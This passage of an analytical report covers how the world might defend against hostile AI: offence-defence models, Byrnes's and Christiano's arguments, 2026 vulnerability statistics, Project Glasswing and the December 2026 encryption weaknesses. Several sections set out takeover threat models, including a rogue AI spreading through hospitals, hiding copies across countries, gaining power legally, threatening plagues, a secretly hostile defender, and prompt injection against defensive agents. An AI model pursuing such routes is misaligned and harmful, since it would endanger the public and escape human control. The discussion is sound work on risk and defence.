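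These statements give their signatories no power over an American or Chinese developer. The White House science adviser told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The United States and China do have a narrow agreement on AI incidents.

Under a proposal that eva b posted on LessWrong, middle powers would form a coalition and use trade restrictions to push other countries, including the superpowers, into a verified ban on superintelligence. The Netherlands would matter more to such a coalition than its size suggests, because chipmakers depend on the Dutch company ASML. But middle powers often depend on the United States for defence. In November, Australia was promoting its AI safety standards in Southeast Asia while also helping the United States take control of AI supply chains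 from China, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).

### What delay could cost poorer countries

Most of the signatories named in news reports are rich, and poorer countries may have more to lose from slower progress. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This argument is stronger where people lack doctors and medicines. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. If more advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about half a million more child deaths.

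The same arithmetic can also favour delay. Half a million lives is about one in 16,000 of the world's population, so a year's delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than that. It would do more harm than good if it only gave a less careful developer time to catch up.

A halt could let people keep the AI they already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Ghanaian pupils could keep their AI mathematics tutor, and clinics without AI tools could still adopt them. But poorer countries would lose later progress, such as new drugs or cheap robots.

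A halt at the frontier also differs from the delay in Latham-Proença's model, where the leaders move ahead and the others wait. If everyone's takeoff started a year later, the eventual ratio between rich and poor would stay the same, or shrink if poorer countries used the year to extend electricity and internet access. But enforcing a halt would probably require strict controls on chips, which could hold back poorer countries, as the American licence rules for Brazil and Indonesia might already do.

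## Whether defensive AI can stop hostile AI

If governments fail to stop the development of dangerous AI, one way for people to defend themselves is to use other AI, for example to fix software flaws before attackers find them, to spot a new disease early or to shut down a rogue system. How well this works depends on how hard attacking is compared with defending, which differs between software, biology and physical attacks. Most of the evidence so far comes from software, where defenders had mostly kept up with attackers as of mid-2026. Nobody has tested defensive AI against a hostile system far more capable than people.

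### The offence–defence balance

Security scholars call this comparison the *offence–defence balance* and often express it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. Each kind of attack and each goal has its own balance. Destroying a port, for instance, may cost far less than capturing it.

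Defenders can send a software fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. They can also read their own source code and logs, which attackers often cannot. But attackers can copy their own tools just as cheaply, and they may need only one way in that defenders have missed.

Defence is slower in biology. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year while the virus kept spreading. AI could speed up the design, but that was already the fastest step. Preventing a biological attack may be easier than containing one, because an attacker has to make a pathogen before releasing it, and companies that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences.

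Physical attacks usually take more preparation. An AI would have to build or seize weapons, supply them and move them, and each step gives the defender a chance to notice. Troops behind cover also have an advantage over troops advancing in the open. Military planners often assume that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through. But the attacker chooses that point, so the defender has to guard the whole front.

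### How the balance shifts as both sides do more

If attackers and defenders both double their efforts, the balance between them can still shift. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and the search for undiscovered software flaws. In both models, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, then helps the defender once effort is high enough.

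This is because partial defences leave gaps. A wall along half a border gives little protection, because attackers can go round it, but a wall twice as long closes the border. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion example, the attacker can cross at ten places. Each crossing has room for one unit of troops per side, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there to break through. The defender spreads its army evenly because it cannot predict where the attack will come. If each army has one unit, the attacker sends everything to one crossing, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. If each army has two or three units, 1.2 units get through. If each army has five, the defender has half a unit at every crossing and nothing gets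 through.

Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it found that the defender missed.

| Flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can use | Chance it can use at least one | Chance it can use at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
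| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% | 29% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% | 29% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The averages come from Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, k × (10 − k) ÷ 10, where k is the number of flaws each side finds. The percentages are an added illustration and don't come from their paper. An attacker that needs only one flaw fails if both sides find exactly the same set. If each side finds five of the ten flaws, there are 252 possible sets, so the chance of a match is 1 in 252.

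Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally good at finding them. If each finds nine and the defender fixes those it finds, an attack that needs only one flaw still succeeds 90% of the time. If the attack needs three flaws, the defender is safe once each side finds eight, because only two remain unfixed. Sophisticated attacks sometimes need several flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows.

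Better AI tools act like extra effort by both sides, so they should help attackers at first, then favour defenders if they become good enough to find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Defenders also benefit if everyone's tools find the same flaws. If each side finds nine flaws out of ten, the attacker has a 90% chance of finding the one the defender missed when the two searches are independent, but no chance when both find the same nine.

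The model assumes a fixed number of flaws, but some researchers doubt that defenders can ever find every flaw. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) predicts that attackers will have a lasting advantage because the number of possible attacks keeps growing. AI-written software could also introduce new flaws.

Missile defence may never reach the point where more effort on both sides favours the defender. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, and a ship fires two at each one, so 4% of missiles get through. If the attacker fires 10 missiles and the ship fires 20 interceptors, an average of 0.4 missiles hit. With 1,000 missiles and 2,000 interceptors, an average of 40 hit. The ship would need a wall of interceptors without gaps, but that many would get in one another's way. Drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in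 turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that very large defensive swarms would eventually win.

### Byrnes's case that good AI may not be enough

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful, well-behaved AGI would often fail to protect the world from an out-of-control AGI, because attacking can be easier than defending, people may not trust their own AI enough to let it act, and defenders may lack the resources.

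Suppose a defensive AI finds a hostile system spreading through a country's hospitals and recommends cutting off the whole network within a minute. If officials spend an hour checking, the hostile system can keep spreading in the meantime. If they let the AI act alone, an error could shut down healthy hospitals, and a defender that was secretly hostile could do much worse. Giving the defender more power makes it more useful, but also increases the harm it could do if officials are wrong to trust it.

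Attackers can also exploit the power given to defensive AI agents. In *prompt injection*, they hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that defensive agents are vulnerable to this technique. A company that gives an agent control of its firewall, for example, may be giving attackers a new way in.

Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. If an attack fails nine times out of ten, they can often try again, whereas a defensive tool that wrongly shuts down a power station could cause a blackout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defenders in critical sectors lack standard methods for checking the quality of AI tools, which slows adoption.

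Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies would solve the problem. The remaining options are extreme, and Byrnes considers them all unlikely to happen. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on a friendly AGI that does not let them correct it, or build a vast defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe.

The problem of trust is worst when an attack takes minutes or hours. If a hostile AI needed years to build factories and armed robots, people would have time to check their own AI's advice before acting on it.

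### Legal limits on the defender

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that having to obey the law could be a major disadvantage for a defensive AI under human control. Its owners are liable for what it does, while a hostile AI can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. If a hostile system's owner refused to switch it off, perhaps only a police AI could lawfully do so, and only if the system was breaking the law. The police would have no grounds to act against an AI that gained power legally, such as by buying companies and lobbying politicians.

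Legal powers also stop at borders. German police could seize a server in Frankfurt, but they would need Brazil's help to seize one in São Paulo. A hostile AI with copies in twenty countries could keep running if even one government was slow or unwilling to act. Some owners might also want their AI to take over, and could use lawyers to protect it.

Obeying the law has advantages too. A defender can openly buy compute, hire staff and ask officials, banks and internet companies for help, while a fugitive AI has to hide or find accomplices. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers by placing it in the police, the army or the security services. They could also loosen the rules it must follow, but this might endanger citizens, especially if the AI was not reliably aligned with its government.

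Companies face tighter limits than states. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm against Iran without its consent. A government facing a hostile AI abroad might also act without the host country's consent, at the risk of starting a conflict with that country.

### Whether one successful attack is enough

Defenders often combine several imperfect protections, an approach that safety engineers call the *Swiss cheese model*. If five independent layers each stop half of all attacks, about 3% get through all five. But layers that protect against hacking do not stop a pathogen.

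The EA Forum post proposes a "single domain theorem", which says that the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in any one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. If a hostile AI could take over by any of five independent routes, and defenders had a 95% chance of blocking each one, their chance of blocking all five would be only 77%.

The theorem is true almost by definition, but it is harder to say whether winning in one domain would ever be enough. A pathogen could kill most people without giving the AI control of anything, and an AI without robots might then lose its power supply. Mass persuasion might lead one government to hand over power, but others could still resist. The post does not settle this, and it calls the overall balance between offence and defence uncertain.

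### Larger resources and earlier access

Defenders may have far more resources than the hostile AI. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and hostile AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with an equally capable aligned AI and as many resources as the hostile AI. If each group can copy whatever the hostile AI does, people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. This argument comes from Jessica Taylor. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) explains that it assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, people with similar resources have one that works about as well.

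Christiano says the assumption "isn't really true" but thinks it is a useful approximation, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people might not know how to build an aligned AI as capable as the hostile one. People are also fragile, so an AI could threaten to release a plague, but people could not use the same threat against it. People also want things other than influence. If the AI devoted all its resources to gaining influence and people devoted only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of influence would rise from 1% to about 9%.

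In the comments, Wei Dai objects that people make mistakes and may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that respects its users' mistaken wishes could lose to one that has no users to satisfy. Another comment asks how people would come to hold 99% of the resources. If the hostile AI was the leading developer's best system, people could start with a much smaller share.

Christiano points out that a large majority need not copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority instead. If only a few data centres were running hostile AI, governments could cut off their power.

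Early access to new models can help defenders even without a large majority. In the ten-flaw example, if a company used a new model to fix nine flaws while attackers with an older one found three, the attackers would have a 30% chance of having found the remaining flaw. If the attackers later got the new model, their chance would be 90% if they found nine flaws at random, but zero if they found the same nine the company had fixed. The head start may be short, since open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by only six or seven months in late 2026.

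Defenders can also attack their own systems before anyone else does. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI agents that carry out realistic attacks, because ordinary searches for flaws are poor at predicting how attackers will combine those flaws.

### Developing defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 that societies should speed up technologies that favour defence, including vaccines, air filters, early detection of disease and software mathematically proven free of certain flaws. He notes that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, have often been unusually free. This approach would also rely less on one powerful government or AI system than Byrnes's options would. If every large building filtered its air well, for instance,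 people inside would have some protection even from airborne pathogens that nobody had identified.

AI security research may have plenty of room to shift towards defence. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted studies of how to attack AI systems and how to protect them. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 1.24 to 1 across 16 reviews of the field, and by an average of 2.15 to 1 in another 21 surveys. Attack research can help defenders by exposing weaknesses, so the right ratio need not be 1 to 1.

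Critics reply that a single cheap weapon with no practical defence would defeat the strategy. Releasing two pathogens may take an attacker little more effort than releasing one, while defenders have to prepare for both. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for, in which case defensive technology might hold it off for only months or years.

A partial shift towards defence could make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because deterrence then requires many weapons and any wars are large. When offence has a very large advantage, wars are more likely but tend to be shorter and less damaging. This result may not apply to a hostile AI trying to remove people from power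 altogether.

### The attacker's dilemma

Many attacks take several steps, and the defender may need to notice only one of them. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich called this the "intruder's dilemma" in 2009. The opposite rule, that an attacker has to succeed only once, holds only if a failed attempt does the attacker little harm.

If an attack brings a gain of 10 when nobody notices it and a loss of 100 when somebody does, it is worth trying only if the chance of detection is below about 9%. If the attack takes twenty steps and the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each one, the overall chance of detection is 18%, so a rational attacker would not try it. Larger attacks often take more steps and involve more accomplices who might talk, so deterrence should be strongest for the most ambitious plans.

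Deterrence works only if the defender survives the attack and can punish the attacker. A hostile AI with hidden copies might lose little if people found one of them. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months might have nothing to lose, and the EA Forum post points out that even a small chance of success could then be worth taking.

### The historical record

Some writers expect the balance between offence and defence to correct itself. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears of a drastic shift towards offence with failed predictions that civilisation would collapse as oil ran out. High oil prices encouraged people to find more oil and use less of it. A rise in successful attacks might similarly lead people to spend more on defence.

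Other optimists point out that death rates from conflict show no clear long-term trend despite centuries of new weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offence and defence, because a low death toll can mean either that defence is easy or that everyone is afraid to attack. Nuclear missiles, for example, are extremely hard to stop, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

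### Attackers and defenders in software in 2026

By mid-2026, people had used AI to find many software flaws, but attackers had exploited few of them. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 1,061 publicly listed flaws found with AI and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

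Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations search for flaws with a model Anthropic had not released to the public, and it reported more than 23,000 findings. According to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), only 126 of these had led to published entries, and attackers had exploited one of those. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who produced the figures, concluded that, so far, frontier models were more likely to be helping defenders than attackers.

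These counts probably make defenders look better than they are. Defenders usually report the flaws they find, but attackers keep theirs secret, so theirs are counted only if somebody notices them. The counts were also made before attackers had much time to use the newest flaws.

Attackers may be getting faster, but the data conflict. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* reports a far steeper fall, from a year to a day. Yet VulnCheck also found that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Such estimates depend heavily on which flaws a tracker includes and the date from which it measures.

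In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of criminals using AI to turn a previously unknown flaw into a working attack. The attack got around two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a widely used administration tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use it on a large scale but made mistakes that probably hampered them. Google's evidence of AI use included a severity score in the code that a model had apparently made up.

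*Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by September, Google's researchers had found that flaws discovered with AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Such a flaw could therefore do more damage if attackers found it before defenders did.

The ten-flaw example also leaves out the delay before users install a fix, and finding a flaw protects nobody until they do. Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them what was wrong. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that in November Google found an AI tool designed to study fixes and write attacks on machines that did not yet have them. Faster discovery of flaws could therefore harm people who update slowly.

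The people who write fixes are a bottleneck too. AI can produce a convincing but false report of a flaw in seconds, and an expert may spend hours or days checking it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in fixes that look helpful. Such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated checks catch only about 62% of attempts.

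Defenders do better in direct contests between AI agents. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 such contests, in which defensive agents fixed 54.3% of flaws while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion. Hospitals and banks have to meet something close to that stricter standard.

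Google's deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to eventually make software harder to attack, once developers use it to check code as they write, but sees a "critical window of risk" before then. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly forecast that better tools would help attackers before they helped defenders. The mild results of early 2026 may therefore not last, since attackers were still learning to use the models, which have since improved.

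Much depends on whether defenders adopt AI as quickly as attackers do. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue that defenders work through as new ones arrive. The average number of open flaws stays the same if AI makes both sides four times as fast, but rises sharply if only the attackers speed up. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also warned that defenders need to adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries. This is hardest for organisations with old systems and little money, or in countries without access to the best models.

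## How some regions could be defended while others are not

An engineer in Seattle can publish a software fix, but it protects a hospital in Malawi only if somebody there installs it. Defence against hostile AI involves many jobs like these, some of which protect everyone while others protect only the places that do them well.

### Best efforts, weakest links and local protection

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some shared goods depend on the largest contribution anyone makes, and others on the smallest. Fixing a software flaw depends on the largest, because once one team publishes a fix, the whole world can use it and slower teams add nothing. Keeping a hostile AI from finding computers to run on depends on the smallest, because the AI may need only one country with unguarded data centres. Much protection is also local. A well-guarded power grid in Chile, for example,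 does little for Peru.

| Job | What the result depends on | Can regions differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and publishing a fix | The best team anywhere | Only if the team withholds the fix, or if nobody checks the software a region uses |
| Keeping a hostile AI from finding a host | The least careful country | Hardly, since an AI that survives anywhere can threaten every region |
| Installing fixes and guarding power grids | Each region's own effort | Yes, a great deal |

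Weakest-link protection, which fails if any one country fails, is hard to achieve even when nearly every country is careful. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of keeping a hostile AI off its computers, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only 14%. At 99.9% each, it would be 82%. But a small country may have too little compute to host a powerful system, so countries with large data centres matter most.

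*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people free ride the most when the best effort decides the outcome and the least when the weakest effort does. Governments may likewise leave the search for flaws to American companies, but each still has a reason not to be the weakest link. That reason matters little if a government cannot afford better security or profits from hosting the AI.

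Publishing a fix can make one region safer and another less safe, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. Suppose attackers know a fifth of the flaws in a widely used program, and defenders then publish fixes for 90% of all its flaws, revealing every one of those to attackers. The table shows the share of the flaws that attackers could use against an average machine in each of three invented countries.

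| Machines with the fixes installed | Usable flaws before publication | Usable flaws after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 47% |

With these numbers, a country that installs the fixes on fewer than 80% of its machines is less protected, until it catches up, than it would have been if nobody had found the flaws.

Rich countries can fail to install fixes too. In 2017 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the worm stopped only when a researcher found a kill switch. That one person's success protected people everywhere, including those who had not installed the fix.

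### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. This was the start of the clearest test so far of who gets defensive AI. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Project Glasswing, as the programme was called, was meant to let defenders fix important software before attackers had a similar model. Twelve of the partners were publicly named, mostly American technology companies and banks. The US government also had access, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated attacks.

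Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It required each to meet its security standards first. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of Indian organisations joined, but does not name them. Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* reports that the telecoms group BT was the first British company to join.

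Anthropic chose partners largely by how many people depended on their software. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This makes sense for a best-effort project, since a fix to a phone's operating system helps users in Lilongwe as much as in Seattle. But choosing partners this way does much less to protect software that only one country uses. If a contractor wrote Malawi's land registry software for a single ministry, no partner would have a reason to examine it, and attackers with a similar model could take their time searching it for vulnerabilities.

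On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the US government showed how quickly access could end when it used export controls to suspend all access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that selected organisations got Mythos back about two weeks later, with the government's permission. Both models returned on 1 July.

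The suspension lasted nineteen days, and many organisations take months to fix a flaw, so it may have done little direct damage. But a hospital under attack in those weeks could not have used either model, and no foreign government could have overruled the decision. Controls on a hosted model can remove a tool that people are already using, whereas chip export controls usually limit what a country can build in future.

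By November, organisations could apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. The software directory TrustList reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic released the model on 9 November for approved security and life sciences organisations. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, but without Fable's safeguards on cyber and biology. Large business customers can also use it through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product.

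The price of searching code with a model is modest for a government. At $8 per million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), reading a program of about a million lines once would cost roughly $80. A thorough search would require many readings and add charges for the model's output, but even a thousand readings would cost $80,000 before those charges. For a finance ministry in a poor country, winning approval and finding people to act on the results are probably harder than paying the bill.

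Shortly after Mythos appeared, OpenAI also made a limited release of a security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It decided to give the European Commission access and offered "trusted access" to security workers whose identity it had verified. The European Union said that Anthropic had offered it Mythos after talks. Both companies widened access over time, but they and the US government decided who would get it next.

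### Whether restricted access helps the countries left out

Anthropic argues that restricting access gives defenders time. In June 2026 it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. If defenders fix shared software before then, everyone who installs the fixes benefits, including people in countries with no access. In August, AI and technology companies signed an open letter predicting that AI attacks would become more numerous and more complicated in the coming months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

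How much the head start achieves depends more on the people who check, report and fix flaws than on the model that finds them. Anthropic describes this work as the bottleneck. Very few of Glasswing's findings had led to published entries when VulnCheck counted them. Some of the others may be in private code, which a company can fix without announcing anything. But finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed, and if that takes a year, attackers may have found it by then with a model of their own.

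Chatham House worries more about dependence, and warned on 3 June that most governments, central banks and companies could come to rely on American firms for their security. It also described the rest of the world as "excluded" from these capabilities, which was too strong because Anthropic had announced Glasswing's expansion the day before. Still, Glasswing's 200 or so members were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic thinks will need such tools.

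According to Chatham House, middle powers can either align with the United States or China, or coordinate with one another. Aligning means offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access and help with infrastructure. This may bring economic benefits but does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The suspension nine days later supported this warning. An ally that had offered everything Washington asked for would still have lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the order covered all access.

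Such dependence is temporary. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by months rather than years, so an excluded country can eventually run a comparable model on its own computers. That may be soon enough for slowly fixing old flaws, but it will be too late if attackers start using a new model within weeks of its release.

Institutions able to use a model may also be scarcer than access to one, an issue *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) raises. A model can produce a list of a thousand software flaws in a weekend. A government then needs people who can tell which reports are true, contact the right supplier, test each fix and take a working payment system offline to install it. It also needs to know what software it runs. A country with 20 qualified staff might benefit more from another 20 than from getting a model earlier.

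However, institutions and access can reinforce each other. People learn to use a tool by having it, and Anthropic's early partners spent the spring developing methods and sharing them with one another. A security team in Nairobi that gets the same model a year later would also be a year behind in experience. AI may reduce the shortage of experts, since many partners now use Mythos to write fixes and check new code before release. But it cannot give a ministry the legal authority to make a private power company install those fixes.

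### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Public-key cryptography* lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key and check each other's digital signatures. Its security rests on mathematical problems that people believed nobody could solve in a reasonable time. A weakness in one of those problems simultaneously affects every country that relies on it.

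The US government learned of the problem before other countries did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing it privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

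*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the threat from its American counterpart through classified channels. Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites, also received a briefing. Most governments presumably found out on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to change their encryption immediately.

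YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) notes that the agency named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms. However, its technical advice told administrators to flag most elliptic curves, a common basis for public-key cryptography, apart from two larger ones. China and Russia have their own national encryption standards and could not tell from the announcement whether those were at risk. Keeping the details secret slows attackers, but it also means the least informed defenders have to guess whether their systems are vulnerable.

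The government and the companies had reasons for this order. The US government could test the findings and help prepare a response, and each additional person who knew the method could have leaked it. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so foreign governments may doubt that it would always warn them promptly. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, which suggests a third could find them without a leak. Anthropic (2026) cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

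The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published *post-quantum* standards, designed to resist future quantum computers. Any country can use these standards, and the new weaknesses do not affect them. The best-effort part of the defence was therefore complete before the threat appeared, but the old encryption still has to be replaced locally, which is slow work.

| Who | Target for the switch |
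|---|---|
| US national security systems | Deadline of 1 January 2027 for new equipment |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| Germany | Transition period runs to 2035 |

These targets cover different things, so they can't be used to rank the countries by speed. Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Martin reports that people who use reputable services and automatically updated devices will get the rest of the improvement without doing anything. The same is true of someone in Lagos with an up-to-date phone. But phones that no longer receive updates, banks' card terminals and power stations' control systems may need new hardware.

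Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, suggests judging readiness by the ability to swap algorithms rather than by confidence in any single one. The theoretical attack that Anthropic announced on 30 November, on standards designed to resist quantum computers, supports this approach. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026), but if a better one follows, countries will have to switch again. Germany's cyber agency recommends combining old and new algorithms during the transition, so that an attacker has to break both (BSI, *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, 2026).

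Delay does lasting harm because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose secrets must stay secret for ten years, and someone becomes able to read the old encryption in year 12. A country that switches to new encryption in year 1 loses nothing, but one that switches in year 9 exposes the seven years of messages it sent after year 2. Switching late cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded, whereas a country that installs a software fix late is at least safe from then on.

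The British agency did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and told people not to worry about their bank accounts. A slow switch would therefore probably first harm governments and companies whose messages foreign intelligence services want to read. Poorer states with weak protection could end up negotiating over minerals, debt or borders with a government that already knows how much they are willing to concede.

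### A comparison with Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines are a recent example of a defence that everyone needed but only a few countries had. On 8 December 2020, Britain became the first country to give a fully tested vaccine outside a trial. COVAX, the international scheme to share vaccines, made its first delivery eleven weeks later, to Ghana. The 600,000 doses were enough to give one each to about 2% of Ghana's people. At the end of 2021, most people in low-income countries had still not received a first dose.

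Many people died because of the delay. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from Covid-19 in their first year, or 19.8 million when they counted all excess deaths. They also estimated that low-income countries would have avoided 45% of their deaths if each had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its population by the end of 2021.

A supplier's government also cut off exports during the COVID-19 pandemic. The vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India halted most vaccine exports in spring 2021 as its own cases surged. Deliveries to COVAX resumed only in November. The scheme had aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. India needed the doses at home, so its decision was easier to defend than withdrawing an AI model from everybody, but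 recipients had no more say in it.

Even when doses arrived, some countries could not use them all before they expired. The Democratic Republic of the Congo received 1.7 million doses in March 2021 and gave back 1.3 million. In December, Nigeria destroyed more than a million expired doses, many of which had arrived only weeks before expiry. These cases support Jili's concern with institutions, but they also show that late and unpredictable supply can make a capable institution look incapable.

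Software fixes should in principle be easier to share than vaccines, because each dose could go to only one person, while a published fix costs almost nothing to copy. The gap in protection could therefore close in weeks for the programs that most of the world uses. A gap like the one in Covid vaccines is more likely where protection depends on scarce local work, such as replacing hospital machines that no longer receive updates. But AI models that find flaws are harder to share than vaccines, because anyone who has one can also use it to attack.

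### Ways to widen defence

Chatham House wants middle powers to negotiate together for access to security models. They would have something to offer, because AI companies want to gain trusted customers and avoid a disaster that disrupts whole systems. A loose network for sharing information about AI risks already includes the European Union, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Its members could add response teams that cross borders in a crisis, and Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host emergency talks.

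A group of countries could also pool the work. One shared centre with 200 experts and an approved model could scan the tax, health and payment systems of 30 small countries, none of which could hire such a team alone. But members would have to show their most sensitive code to foreigners, and would argue about whose systems came first. The centre would still depend on a company's approval and on American export rules. An open-weight model would remove that dependence but would be some months behind the approved one.

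Giving more organisations access gives attackers more chances to steal it. If every approved organisation had an independent 0.1% chance each year of letting an attacker use its account, the annual chance of at least one failure would be 18% for 200 organisations and 86% for 2,000. For hundreds of thousands, it would be almost certain. One failure need not be catastrophic, because a developer can watch for misuse and cancel a stolen account, but the developer could not recall stolen model parameters.

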